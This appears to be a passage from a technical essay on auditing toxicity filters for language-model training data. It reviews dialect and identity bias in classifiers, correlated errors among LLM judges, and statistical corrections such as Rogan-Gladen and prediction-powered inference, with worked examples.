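Dialect still affects the scores of much newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 language models on the same sentences in African American English and standard English. Eighteen of them rated the African American version as more toxic, and all 19 rated it as angrier. In a separate experiment, 18 of the models rated texts as more aggressive when they contained names associated with Black people. Because the sentences in the dialect experiment were matched, differences in content can't explain its results. However, an auditor can't infer from the number of biased models how many documents would cross a given threshold.

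Ghimire's comparison has the opposite weakness. On 10,000 tweets in each dialect, toxic-bert's average toxicity score was 0.279 for African American English and 0.148 for standard English. The two sets contained different tweets, and Ghimire assumed all of them were harmless, so part of the gap could reflect a real difference in toxicity. The dialect labels also came from an older model.

Newer evidence on identity words is mixed. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four training-data filters, including Dolma's, and three guard models, which are language models that screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs. The test sentences came from Common Crawl and mentioned a gender or a region. Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's guard model, flagged 68.3% of the sentences with transgender mentions and 43.6% of those with cisgender mentions. It flagged 56.5% of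 the sentences that mentioned women and 42.1% of those that mentioned men. Filtering with a list of sexual vocabulary used to clean C4 produced similar gaps.

The comparison includes only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so these figures are not false positive rates and can't show how often a classifier flags an ordinary mention of a transgender person. The sentences also differ in content. The vocabulary list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central America, so nearly all of them contained a sexual term. Many may have been advertisements for sex rather than neutral mentions of the region.

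Stranisci and colleagues had two students read 500 of the sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged. This suggests many false alarms, but the team had favored sentences on which the systems disagreed when choosing the 500, so the percentage doesn't apply to the web as a whole.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, avoid the problem of differing content by changing only the group. They used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech classifiers, and filled each one with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For each group they computed

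excess error = error rate for the group − average error rate for the other six groups

over the same templates. They tested four recent language models from Chinese developers. On all the HateCheck cases, one of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. On the shared templates, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Most of the original gap came from slurs that Black people use among themselves, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

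So a group's name alone seems to cause fewer false alarms in these models than in the classifiers of 2021, but reclaimed slurs remain a problem. Other models still wrongly flag plain language. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of content moderation by language models, reports that the small versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral both flagged a person's statement that coming out to their parents was hard but "freeing".

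### Hostile text without trigger words

The four models that Wang and Song tested had balanced accuracies between 95.3% and 96.6% on HateCheck, but some missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about the other groups. The difference was 8.3 percentage points for Tencent's Hy4 Preview and 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" but described the same sentence about women as personal dislike and did not flag it. It gave similar explanations in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the statement about women but caught it for another group.

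A clearer definition did not solve this. Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the instructions. Hy4's excess for women fell only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. The excess for immigrants, whom the definition doesn't list, rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. An auditor using this model would undercount hatred of women relative to hatred of other groups, and could change the count for immigrants by editing the instructions.

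Sabadin and colleagues tested for both kinds of error in eleven languages. Their harmless cases, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it, resembled hate. Their hateful cases contained no slurs, swearing or open insults. The table gives the results for English and Arabic.

| System | Harmless flagged, English | Hateful missed, English | Harmless flagged, Arabic | Hateful missed, Arabic |
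|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 4.3% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 43.9% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% | 43.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% | 8.6% | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 69.0% | 15.9% |

The keyword list flags almost nothing in Arabic and misses all the hateful statements, so an audit that reported only false alarms would make it look the fairest to Arabic speakers. In English, most of the hateful statements it caught contained words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused its false alarms. PolyGuard, a guard model that covers 17 languages, caught nearly all the hateful English statements but also flagged most of the harmless ones.

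A different threshold would change these figures without making a system better at telling hateful text from harmless text. So Sabadin and colleagues also estimated the chance that a system scores a random hateful case above a random harmless one, regardless of threshold. Guessing would give 50%. In English, the toxicity classifier scored 52% and PolyGuard 87%. In Arabic, PolyGuard and the large Qwen3Guard reached only 59%.

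The cases are difficult by design, so the error rates on ordinary web text would be lower. The guard models were also built for a different task, screening requests to chatbots. Sabadin and colleagues conclude that systems should classify a message by what it does, such as asking a child to keep a secret, rather than by its words, but they acknowledge that their experiment doesn't test whether this would work better. Two of them work for a company that builds systems of this kind.

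### Language models as raters of social bias

A text can express a stereotype without being toxic, so auditors often ask a language model to rate bias directly. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used Claude and GLM-4.7 to rate bias in answers about international conflicts. Two people also rated 50 pairs of answers, and they agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Claude's kappa with them was 0.50 and GLM's was 0.33. Half of the pairs were chosen because they were hard. On the other half, which were chosen at random, Claude's kappa with the two people was 0.69, and theirs with each other was 0.81.

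GLM's bias scores were about 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude's, but the two judges ranked the tested models almost identically. Either judge might therefore be adequate for ranking models, but the absolute bias scores depend on which one the auditor picks. The study also hid the country names to test whether they affected Claude's scores. The scores barely changed, which is some evidence against an identity-word error in this judge.

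High overall agreement with people can hide poor agreement on text about one group. *FairI Tales* (2025), a study of bias in Indian contexts, compared language-model raters with human annotators on 250 pairs of answers and found about 90% agreement for Llama 3.3, which leaves some 24 disagreements. If 25 of the pairs concerned one community, nearly all of the disagreements could be among those 25 without changing the overall figure.

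*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Their accuracy in predicting human preferences was 4% lower on average for African American English than for white mainstream English, and they often gave the mainstream version of a text a higher score.

A study of bias can inherit these errors from the classifiers it uses to measure bias. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) compares models' answers to prompts in African American and standard English. It scores toxicity with Detoxify, the successor to the classifier that Ghimire tested, and has GPT-4o rate social bias from 1 to 5. If a model answers in the dialect of the prompt and the classifier rates African American English as more toxic, answers in that dialect will get higher toxicity scores even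 when their content is the same. Rewriting a sample of the answers in the other dialect and scoring both versions would show how much of the difference in scores comes from the classifier.

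## What happens when the filter and the auditor make the same mistakes?

An auditor that makes the same mistakes as the filter will miss the toxic documents that the filter left behind. In the extreme case, the filter and the auditor are the same classifier. In the invented corpus, the classifier flags 10.89 million documents, and removing them leaves 989 million, including 100,000 toxic ones. If the developers then run the same classifier over the remaining documents at the same threshold, it flags none, so they would report a toxic share of zero. They would get the same result if the classifier had found only 10% of the toxic documents, because the filter has already removed everything the classifier would flag.

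Tests of a finished model can be circular in the same way. Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to filter training data and to score the model's output, so their human ratings were an essential check.

### Documents that two classifiers both miss

Suppose the auditor uses a second classifier, also with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. How much it adds depends on the error correlation, which measures how far the two classifiers err on the same documents. To compute it, an auditor writes a 1 for each document a classifier gets wrong and a 0 for each it gets right, then takes the correlation between the two lists (the phi coefficient, φ). A value of 0 means that the errors are independent, and 1 means that both classifiers err on exactly the same documents. If each misses a share m of the toxic documents, then

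share missed by both = m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

If the two classifiers' misses are independent, they both miss 0.1² = 1% of the million toxic documents, or 10,000. If the misses have a correlation of 0.4, they both miss 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 4.6%, or 46,000. The second classifier then finds only 54,000 of the 100,000 toxic documents that the filter let through, so its recall falls from 90% on the original corpus to 54% on the filtered one.

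Shared false alarms make the filter look better than it is. If the false alarms also have a correlation of 0.4, the second classifier flags 1.089% of the original corpus and 0.605% of the filtered one. Most of this drop (0.40 of the 0.48 percentage points) comes from removing harmless documents that both classifiers flag.

An auditor might instead trust only the documents that both classifiers flag. If the classifiers' errors are independent, 89% of these documents are toxic, compared with 8.3% of those that a single classifier flags. If both kinds of error have a correlation of 0.4, only 17% are toxic, because both classifiers wrongly flag about 4 million of the same harmless documents.

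### Estimating the misses from the overlap

Ecologists who want to know how many animals live in an area sometimes catch and mark some, release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of marked animals in the second batch tells them how much of the population they caught the first time. An auditor can apply this method, called capture-recapture, to two classifiers:

estimated number missed by both = (found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both

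Suppose people have checked all the flags, so only toxic documents count. With independent misses, each classifier finds 90,000 documents that the other misses, and both find 810,000. The formula gives 90,000² / 810,000 = 10,000 documents missed by both, which is correct. With a correlation of 0.4, each finds 54,000 that the other misses, and both find 846,000. The formula then gives 54,000² / 846,000, or about 3,400, but the true number is 46,000.

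| Correlation of misses | Missed by both | Capture-recapture estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 28,000 | 6,300 |
| 0.4 | 46,000 | 3,400 |
| 0.6 | 64,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0 |

The estimate falls as the true number rises. A large overlap can mean that both classifiers find nearly everything or that both find the same easy documents, and the formula assumes the first. This problem is familiar in public health, where researchers estimate the size of a population from two lists of patients. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that people on one list are often more likely to be on the other, which makes the estimate too low. Testing whether the lists are independent takes at least three sources, according to *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada*.

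*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used the method on text. In a sample of 2,000 betting markets, a keyword search found 49 relevant ones and a search by meaning found 56, with 30 in common. Together the searches found 75, and the estimated total was 91. Because the searches probably missed some of the same markets, the study uses the estimate as a check on its methods rather than as a true total.

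Unchecked false alarms would make the estimate too high rather than too low. With both correlations at 0.4, applying the formula to all the flags in the invented corpus would give 24 million toxic documents instead of one million.

### The effective number of raters

Adding more classifiers or language models to a panel has a similar limit. The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters that would carry as much information as the panel:

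effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation)

Here k is the number of raters, and the mean correlation is over all pairs of raters. If each rater's error has variance σ², the average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n, and the average of k correlated errors has variance (σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation). Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula. As the panel grows, the effective number of raters approaches 1 divided by the mean correlation, so a panel with a mean correlation of 0.4 is never equivalent to more than 2.5 independent raters.

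In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had already answered for each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Even when the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

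Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. If 55 people choose one answer and 45 choose another, nine models that give the second answer all count as wrong. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the result, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

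Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found less overlap among smaller models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). They gave five open models two prompts each, making ten raters, and asked which of two chatbot answers was better. On 1,133 pairs of answers, the mean correlation was 0.206 and the ten raters were worth 3.51. On another dataset, about the safety of answers, they were worth 2.89. The team also compared panels on the same 400 pairs:

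| Panel | Average accuracy | Mean correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten raters from five open models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel with the lowest effective number had the most accurate majority vote, so the effective number can't rank panels by quality. It shows how much more confident to be when several raters agree, and ignoring it can make a result look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs from the worst-affected category and tested the ten raters' votes for a significant difference. They found one 79% of the time when they counted each of the 1,000 votes as an independent observation, and 52% of the time when they counted each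 pair once.

The closest result to a toxicity audit comes from *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), in which 32 language models judged whether each of 1,000 online comments was toxic. At least 50 people had rated each comment. The 32 models were equivalent to 1.68 models with independent errors, which implies a mean correlation of about 0.58 between the models' errors. The share of models that called a comment toxic estimated the share of people who did about as accurately as the answers of one or two randomly chosen people would.

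None of these studies measured an audit of training data. Li and colleagues took equal numbers of comments from five levels of toxicity, so their sample had far more toxic and borderline text than a web crawl would.

Their figure also combines misses with false alarms, which can hide shared misses when toxic documents are rare. In the invented corpus, each classifier makes 9.99 million false alarms and 100,000 misses. If the misses had a correlation of 0.4 and the false alarms were independent, the correlation over all errors would be only 0.004. The two classifiers would appear to be worth 1.99 raters, yet they would both miss the same 46,000 toxic documents. To detect shared misses, an auditor has to measure the correlation among toxic documents alone.

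Averaging does not remove systematic error either. Ten independent classifiers like the one in the example would still flag 1.089% of the original corpus on average.

### Why models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors, covering more than 350 models. It uses two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. On the larger leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random guessing. On the smaller one, the figures were 60% and 33%.

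The random baseline assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be chosen, so some of the agreement may come from questions with one especially plausible wrong answer. The measure also doesn't work for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a document is toxic, because two raters who are both wrong always give the same answer. The study is still useful for comparing possible causes.

Switching to another company's model is a weak safeguard against shared errors, because a shared developer has a fairly small effect on them. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often on one leaderboard and 2.2 points more often on the other. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found that models from the same family shared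 more errors on one dataset but fewer on another.

Shared training data is a plausible cause, since most developers train on the same public web pages, but these studies couldn't compare the models' training texts. In data filtering, the connection between filter and auditor is sometimes documented. For example, an auditor who used Llama to check the Apertus toxicity classifiers or the FineWeb-Edu filter would be using the model that labelled their training data.

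Some documents are also harder than others for any classifier. Suppose that a tenth of the toxic documents in the invented corpus are politely worded, and that two classifiers each miss 67% of these and 3.7% of the rest. Each classifier then has an overall recall of 90%. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of document, the correlation between their misses over all toxic documents is 0.4. About 45,000 of the 46,000 toxic documents they both miss are politely worded.

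Kohli estimated that differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which can miss items that are easy for people but hard for models, as a politely worded insult may be.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even after accounting for company and architecture. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected by chance. This correction matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic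 and xAI all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would.

Wrong reference labels could explain part of this trend. Suppose 4% of a test's labels are wrong and two models each make real errors on a random 4% of the items. Measured against the labels, both models would be about 92% accurate and their error correlation would be 0.46, even though their real errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues tested for this by flipping up to 10% of the labels, which raised the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they tested the open models, which make so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels hardly affect the correlation, whereas label errors would affect the most accurate panel the most.

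Shared errors also distort evaluations in which one model marks another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overstates the accuracy of weaker models because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. On a set of hard exam questions reported by Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

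### Do panels help?

The argument for panels is that models from different developers have different quirks, which partly cancel out. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter et al., 2024) tested this with three small models from Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa, on three sets of questions.

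| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel did better than GPT-4, a much larger model, on all three sets and cost about a seventh as much. Each model tended to overrate its own answers, and using a panel reduced this bias. The comparison with GPT-4 depended partly on the wording of the prompt, though. Telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

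Kohli replies that panels beat the average judge, not the best one. In Kohli's tests, the best single model was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 percentage points on one set of sentence pairs and by 2.5 points on another, and the two were about equal on a third. The results of Verga and colleagues only partly fit this claim. Their panel narrowly beat its best member on two sets of questions and lost to it on the third. The panel also matched human voters' ranking of chatbots more closely than any of its three members did.

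The best judge is also hard to identify beforehand. In Kohli's tests, it was a Qwen model on one dataset and a Claude model on another. Identifying the best judge requires human labels, and measuring its accuracy on the same items used to choose it tends to overstate its accuracy. An auditor without labels may reasonably prefer a panel, because using several judges protects against choosing a bad one.

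Panels also do well when models that err tend to give different wrong answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, but were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 difficult science questions. It classifies four of these six cases as genuine shared errors and traces each to a convention or rule of thumb that all the models had used. With a yes-or-no toxicity label, there is only one possible wrong answer, so models that err on the same item always agree.

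Choosing models that make different mistakes can improve a panel. Li and colleagues compared all possible panels of five and of seven models, and the most accurate individual models never made up the best panel. Replacing one or two of them with weaker models that made different mistakes raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains could be smaller on new ones.

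A weak model is a worse auditor of a strong one than the low correlation between their errors suggests. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading and open models, compared with 0.44 among the leading models. But the open models made many more errors overall, with an error rate of 34% compared with 11% for the leading models. At those rates, an open model would repeat about 43% of a leading model's errors, and another leading model would repeat about 50%.

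Developers often filter with a small classifier and audit with a large language model, but the two may make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two models that only choose among fixed answers with language models that reason before answering. The models graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts on 5,003 points. On the first fixed-answer model's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the error, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. For the second fixed-answer model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

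These fixed-answer models are more capable than most filters, and the second is itself an adapted language model. The human raters may also have followed conventions missing from the instructions, in which case every model would deviate from them in the same direction. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a different type of model will make different errors.

### Checks without human labels

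If two classifiers disagree about a document, one of them must be wrong. With correlations of 0.4, the two classifiers in the example disagree on about 12 million documents of the original corpus, so at least one of them is wrong on 6 million or more. Each is actually wrong on 10.09 million, because both are also wrong on another 4.1 million documents where they give the same answer.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to a set standard, such as getting more than half of each kind of answer right. The method goes through every possible number of correct answers of each kind, and the alarm sounds if the judges couldn't all meet the standard in any of these cases. In an example with 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, it showed that GPT-4 and a group of human graders couldn't both meet the standard. The alarm never sounds falsely,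 but it doesn't identify the judge at fault. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that it also doesn't sound when all the judges share a mistake.

A more ambitious method estimates each rater's error rates from the votes alone. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for errors in patient records. For toxicity classifiers it works as follows:

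1. Give each document a starting probability of being toxic, such as the share of classifiers that flagged it.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate the toxic share of the corpus and each classifier's recall and false positive rate.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate each document's probability. A flag from a classifier with few estimated false alarms counts for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

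The standard version assumes that the classifiers err independently among examples with the same true label. Three classifiers can produce eight patterns of votes, and because the shares of these patterns add up to 1, seven of the shares are independent. That is just enough information to estimate the seven unknowns, which are the toxic share and each classifier's recall and false positive rate.

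If classifiers can share errors in any pattern, their votes alone can't determine how many documents are toxic or how often each classifier is wrong. With k classifiers, the votes supply 2^k − 1 independent frequencies, but there are 2 × (2^k − 1) + 1 unknowns, because toxic and harmless documents can each have their own pattern of votes and the share of toxic documents is also unknown. Adding classifiers never closes this gap. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) had the same problem with medical tests in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*. When they added terms for dependence between the tests, there was no longer a unique estimate, so they had to limit the number of unknowns.

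Suppose three classifiers flag exactly the same 10.89 million documents. Perhaps all of these are toxic and the classifiers are perfect, or perhaps only 900,000 are toxic and the classifiers have missed another 100,000 toxic ones. The votes are identical in both cases, so which one is true can't be determined from them. The Dawid-Skene method would conclude that the classifiers are perfect, since it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy.

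Less extreme cases lead to the same kind of error. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* notes that if medical tests shared errors, such models would overestimate their accuracy. That study found no convincing sign of shared errors among its own genetic tests, so assuming independent errors can be reasonable. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that this assumption tends to fail when tests work in similar ways or when all of them detect severe cases more easily, and both are true of toxicity classifiers.

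In Kohli's tests, the Dawid-Skene method did slightly worse than a simple majority vote on one dataset (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on another (89.5% against 88.7%). In simulations for *Latent Class Analysis*, a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, related models sometimes gave badly biased estimates of prevalence and recall. The bias was most worrying when the disease was rare, and it could remain even when different models agreed. The simulated samples had only a few hundred people, but a larger sample wouldn't remove a bias caused by shared errors. When a model fits poorly, the study recommends finding the true disease status of some of the people tested.

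## How does a small human-labeled sample correct an estimate?

An auditor can correct the share that a classifier flags in a very large sample by having people label a few thousand random documents and running the classifier on the same ones.

Suppose people label 2,000 random documents from a corpus, with these results:

| | Toxic | Not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 50 | 120 |
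| Not flagged | 30 | 1,850 | 1,880 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

The classifier flags 6.0% of the 2,000 human-labeled documents and 6.3% of a very large random sample from the same corpus. The human labels alone give a toxic share of 5.0%, with a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000), or 0.49 percentage points, and a 95% margin of ±0.96 points (1.96 standard errors). Three methods of combining the human labels with the classifier's 6.3% give estimates of 5.4%, 5.3% and 5.2%.

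### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Medical researchers had this problem with screening tests long before there were toxicity classifiers. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave a correction. It starts from the identity used for the invented corpus:

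flagged share = false positive rate + prevalence × J

Solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / J

With the exact error rates of the invented corpus, this formula gives the true value, (1.089% − 1%) / 0.89 = 0.1%. In the new example, the auditor has to estimate the error rates. Recall is 70/100, or 70%, and the false positive rate is 50/1,900, or 2.63%, so J is 0.674. The corrected estimate is (6.3% − 2.63%) / 0.674 = 5.4%.

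Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance as a sum of three terms:

variance = [q(1 − q)/N + R(1 − R)π²/n₁ + F(1 − F)(1 − π)²/n₀] / J²

The first term is the sampling error of q, the flagged share among the N documents in the large sample, and it is close to zero when N is in the millions. The second is the uncertainty about the recall R, which the auditor estimates from only the n₁ toxic documents that people found. The third is the uncertainty about the false positive rate F, which the auditor estimates from the n₀ harmless ones. It usually matters more when the estimated prevalence π is small, because nearly all documents are then harmless. Dividing by J² inflates all three terms. In the example the margin is about ±1.2 points, so the estimate is less precise with the classifier than with the human labels alone.

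In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false alarm among 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these errors gives an estimated prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the sample of 32 uninfected people. Without that one false alarm, the estimate would have been 5.7%.

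The formula can also give a negative prevalence, which is impossible, if the estimated false positive rate is higher than the flagged share. If an auditor of the invented corpus knew the classifier's recall exactly and estimated its false positive rate from 2,000 harmless documents, the estimated toxic share would be below zero about a third of the time. When J is zero, the formula gives no estimate.

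### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a different approach, which doesn't need the recall or the false positive rate. Their method, PPI, measures the classifier's average error and adds it back:

PPI estimate = flagged share in large sample + average of (human label − classifier label) in human-labeled sample

Each label is 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless. In the example, the 30 misses each count as +1 and the 50 false alarms as −1, so the average difference is −20/2,000, or −1 percentage point. The corrected estimate is 6.3% − 1% = 5.3%.

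This estimate is unbiased, which means that over many random samples it would average out to the true share. The proof takes one line. Write E for the average over all possible samples, Y for the human label and f for the classifier's label. Then

E(estimate) = E(f) + E(Y) − E(f) = E(Y)

The classifier's average is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels whatever the classifier does. The proof therefore holds even if the classifier makes many errors, or if its errors depend on those of the filter that cleaned the corpus. It does require that the human-labeled documents be a random sample of the same corpus, that their labels be correct, and that the classifier be fixed before anyone looks at those labels.

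Some deliberately bad classifiers make this clearer:

- A classifier that flags everything has a flagged share of 100% and an average difference of 5% − 100%, so PPI returns the 5.0% from the human labels.
- The same happens when an auditor reruns the filter's own classifier on the text it has filtered. The audit is now valid, but the classifier adds no information.
- A classifier that flips a coin for each document also leaves the estimate unbiased, but the margin grows from ±0.96 points to about ±2.4.

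The coin flips do harm because PPI replaces one source of sampling error with two others:

variance = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

Here n is the number of human-labeled documents. The first term is the sampling error of the flagged share in the large sample, and the second is the uncertainty about the average difference. For yes-or-no labels, Var(Y − f) is the share of documents on which people and the classifier disagree, minus the square of the average difference. In the example, they disagree on 80 of the 2,000 documents, so Var(Y − f) is 0.04 − 0.01² = 0.0399. The variance of the human labels is larger, 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. PPI therefore has a margin of ±0.88 points, compared with ±0.96 for the human labels alone.

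The large sample has to be much larger than the labeled one. If the large sample had only 20,000 documents, the first term would no longer be negligible and the margin would be ±0.94 points, almost the same as without the classifier.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested prediction-powered inference (PPI) on datasets with known answers. One test estimated the share of galaxies with spiral arms, using images that volunteers had already classified. The team hid most of the volunteers' labels and used the rest as the human-labeled sample, repeating this 100 times. Treating an image classifier's output as the truth gave an interval that missed the real share. PPI's intervals were valid and much narrower than those from the visible human labels alone. The team acknowledges that survey statisticians already knew the formula for averages as the difference estimator.

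### PPI++ and the weight on the classifier

PPI adds the classifier's whole contribution even if the classifier is poor. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply that contribution by a weight w:

estimate = human share + w × (flagged share in large sample − flagged share in human-labeled sample)

A weight of 0 gives the human labels alone, and a weight of 1 gives PPI. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because both flagged shares have the same expected value and their difference averages zero. The choice of w therefore affects only the variance:

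variance = [Var(Y) + w² × Var(f) − 2w × Cov(Y, f)]/n + w² × Var(f)/N

The covariance, Cov(Y, f), is positive if the classifier tends to flag the documents that people call toxic. The terms with w² are the noise that the classifier brings in, and the term with −2w is the noise that it removes. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)]

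In the example, the covariance is 70/2,000 − 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.032, and Var(f) is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. With a very large N, the weight is 0.57. The estimate is 5.0% + 0.57 × 0.3 points = 5.2%, and the margin falls to ±0.75 points.

The best weight is 0 for the coin-flipping classifier and −0.57 for a classifier that always gives the opposite of the original classifier's answer. With the second classifier, the margin is again ±0.75 points. At the best weight, the variance can't exceed that of the human labels alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, and they also prove a limit on how many labels such methods can save.

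In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) had already used a weight of this kind to evaluate systems that summarize articles and answer questions. They combined human ratings of the systems' output with automatic scores, such as one based on overlap with a reference text. They proved that, for a given correlation between the scores and the ratings, no unbiased estimator has a lower worst-case variance than theirs.

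In practice, the auditor estimates the weight from the same labels that go into the estimate, which introduces a small bias. Chaganty and colleagues show that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Four times as many labels would cut the bias to a quarter and the standard error to half, so the bias soon stops mattering. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports simulations in which an estimated weight did almost as well as the ideal one with as few as 20 labels, but the simulated data followed a bell curve. Among 20 documents from the example corpus, the auditor would expect to find one toxic document, which is too few to estimate a covariance.

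Training the classifier on the human-labeled sample is worse, because it then fits those documents unusually well and its errors look smaller than they are in the rest of the corpus. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports simulations with 500 data points in which PPI's 95% intervals contained the true value only 58% of the time when 10% of the points had labels, and 91% when 30% did.

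The remedy is cross-fitting, in which the auditor divides the labeled documents into parts and measures, on each part, the errors of a classifier trained on the others. In the simulations, this brought coverage close to 95% once 20% of the points had labels. The same problem can arise without training, for instance if an auditor tries several thresholds or prompts on the 2,000 documents and keeps the one that agrees best with the human labels.

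### Why the estimates differ

The Rogan-Gladen estimator fits the same formula. Putting the human-labeled sample's own flagged share of 6.0% into it returns exactly 5.0%, and each extra point in the flagged share adds 1/J, or 1.48 points. All the methods therefore start from the human labels and differ only in the weight:

| Method | Weight | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 5.0% | ±0.96 points |
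| PPI++ | 0.57 | 5.2% | ±0.75 points |
| PPI | 1 | 5.3% | ±0.88 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.48 | 5.4% | ±1.2 points |

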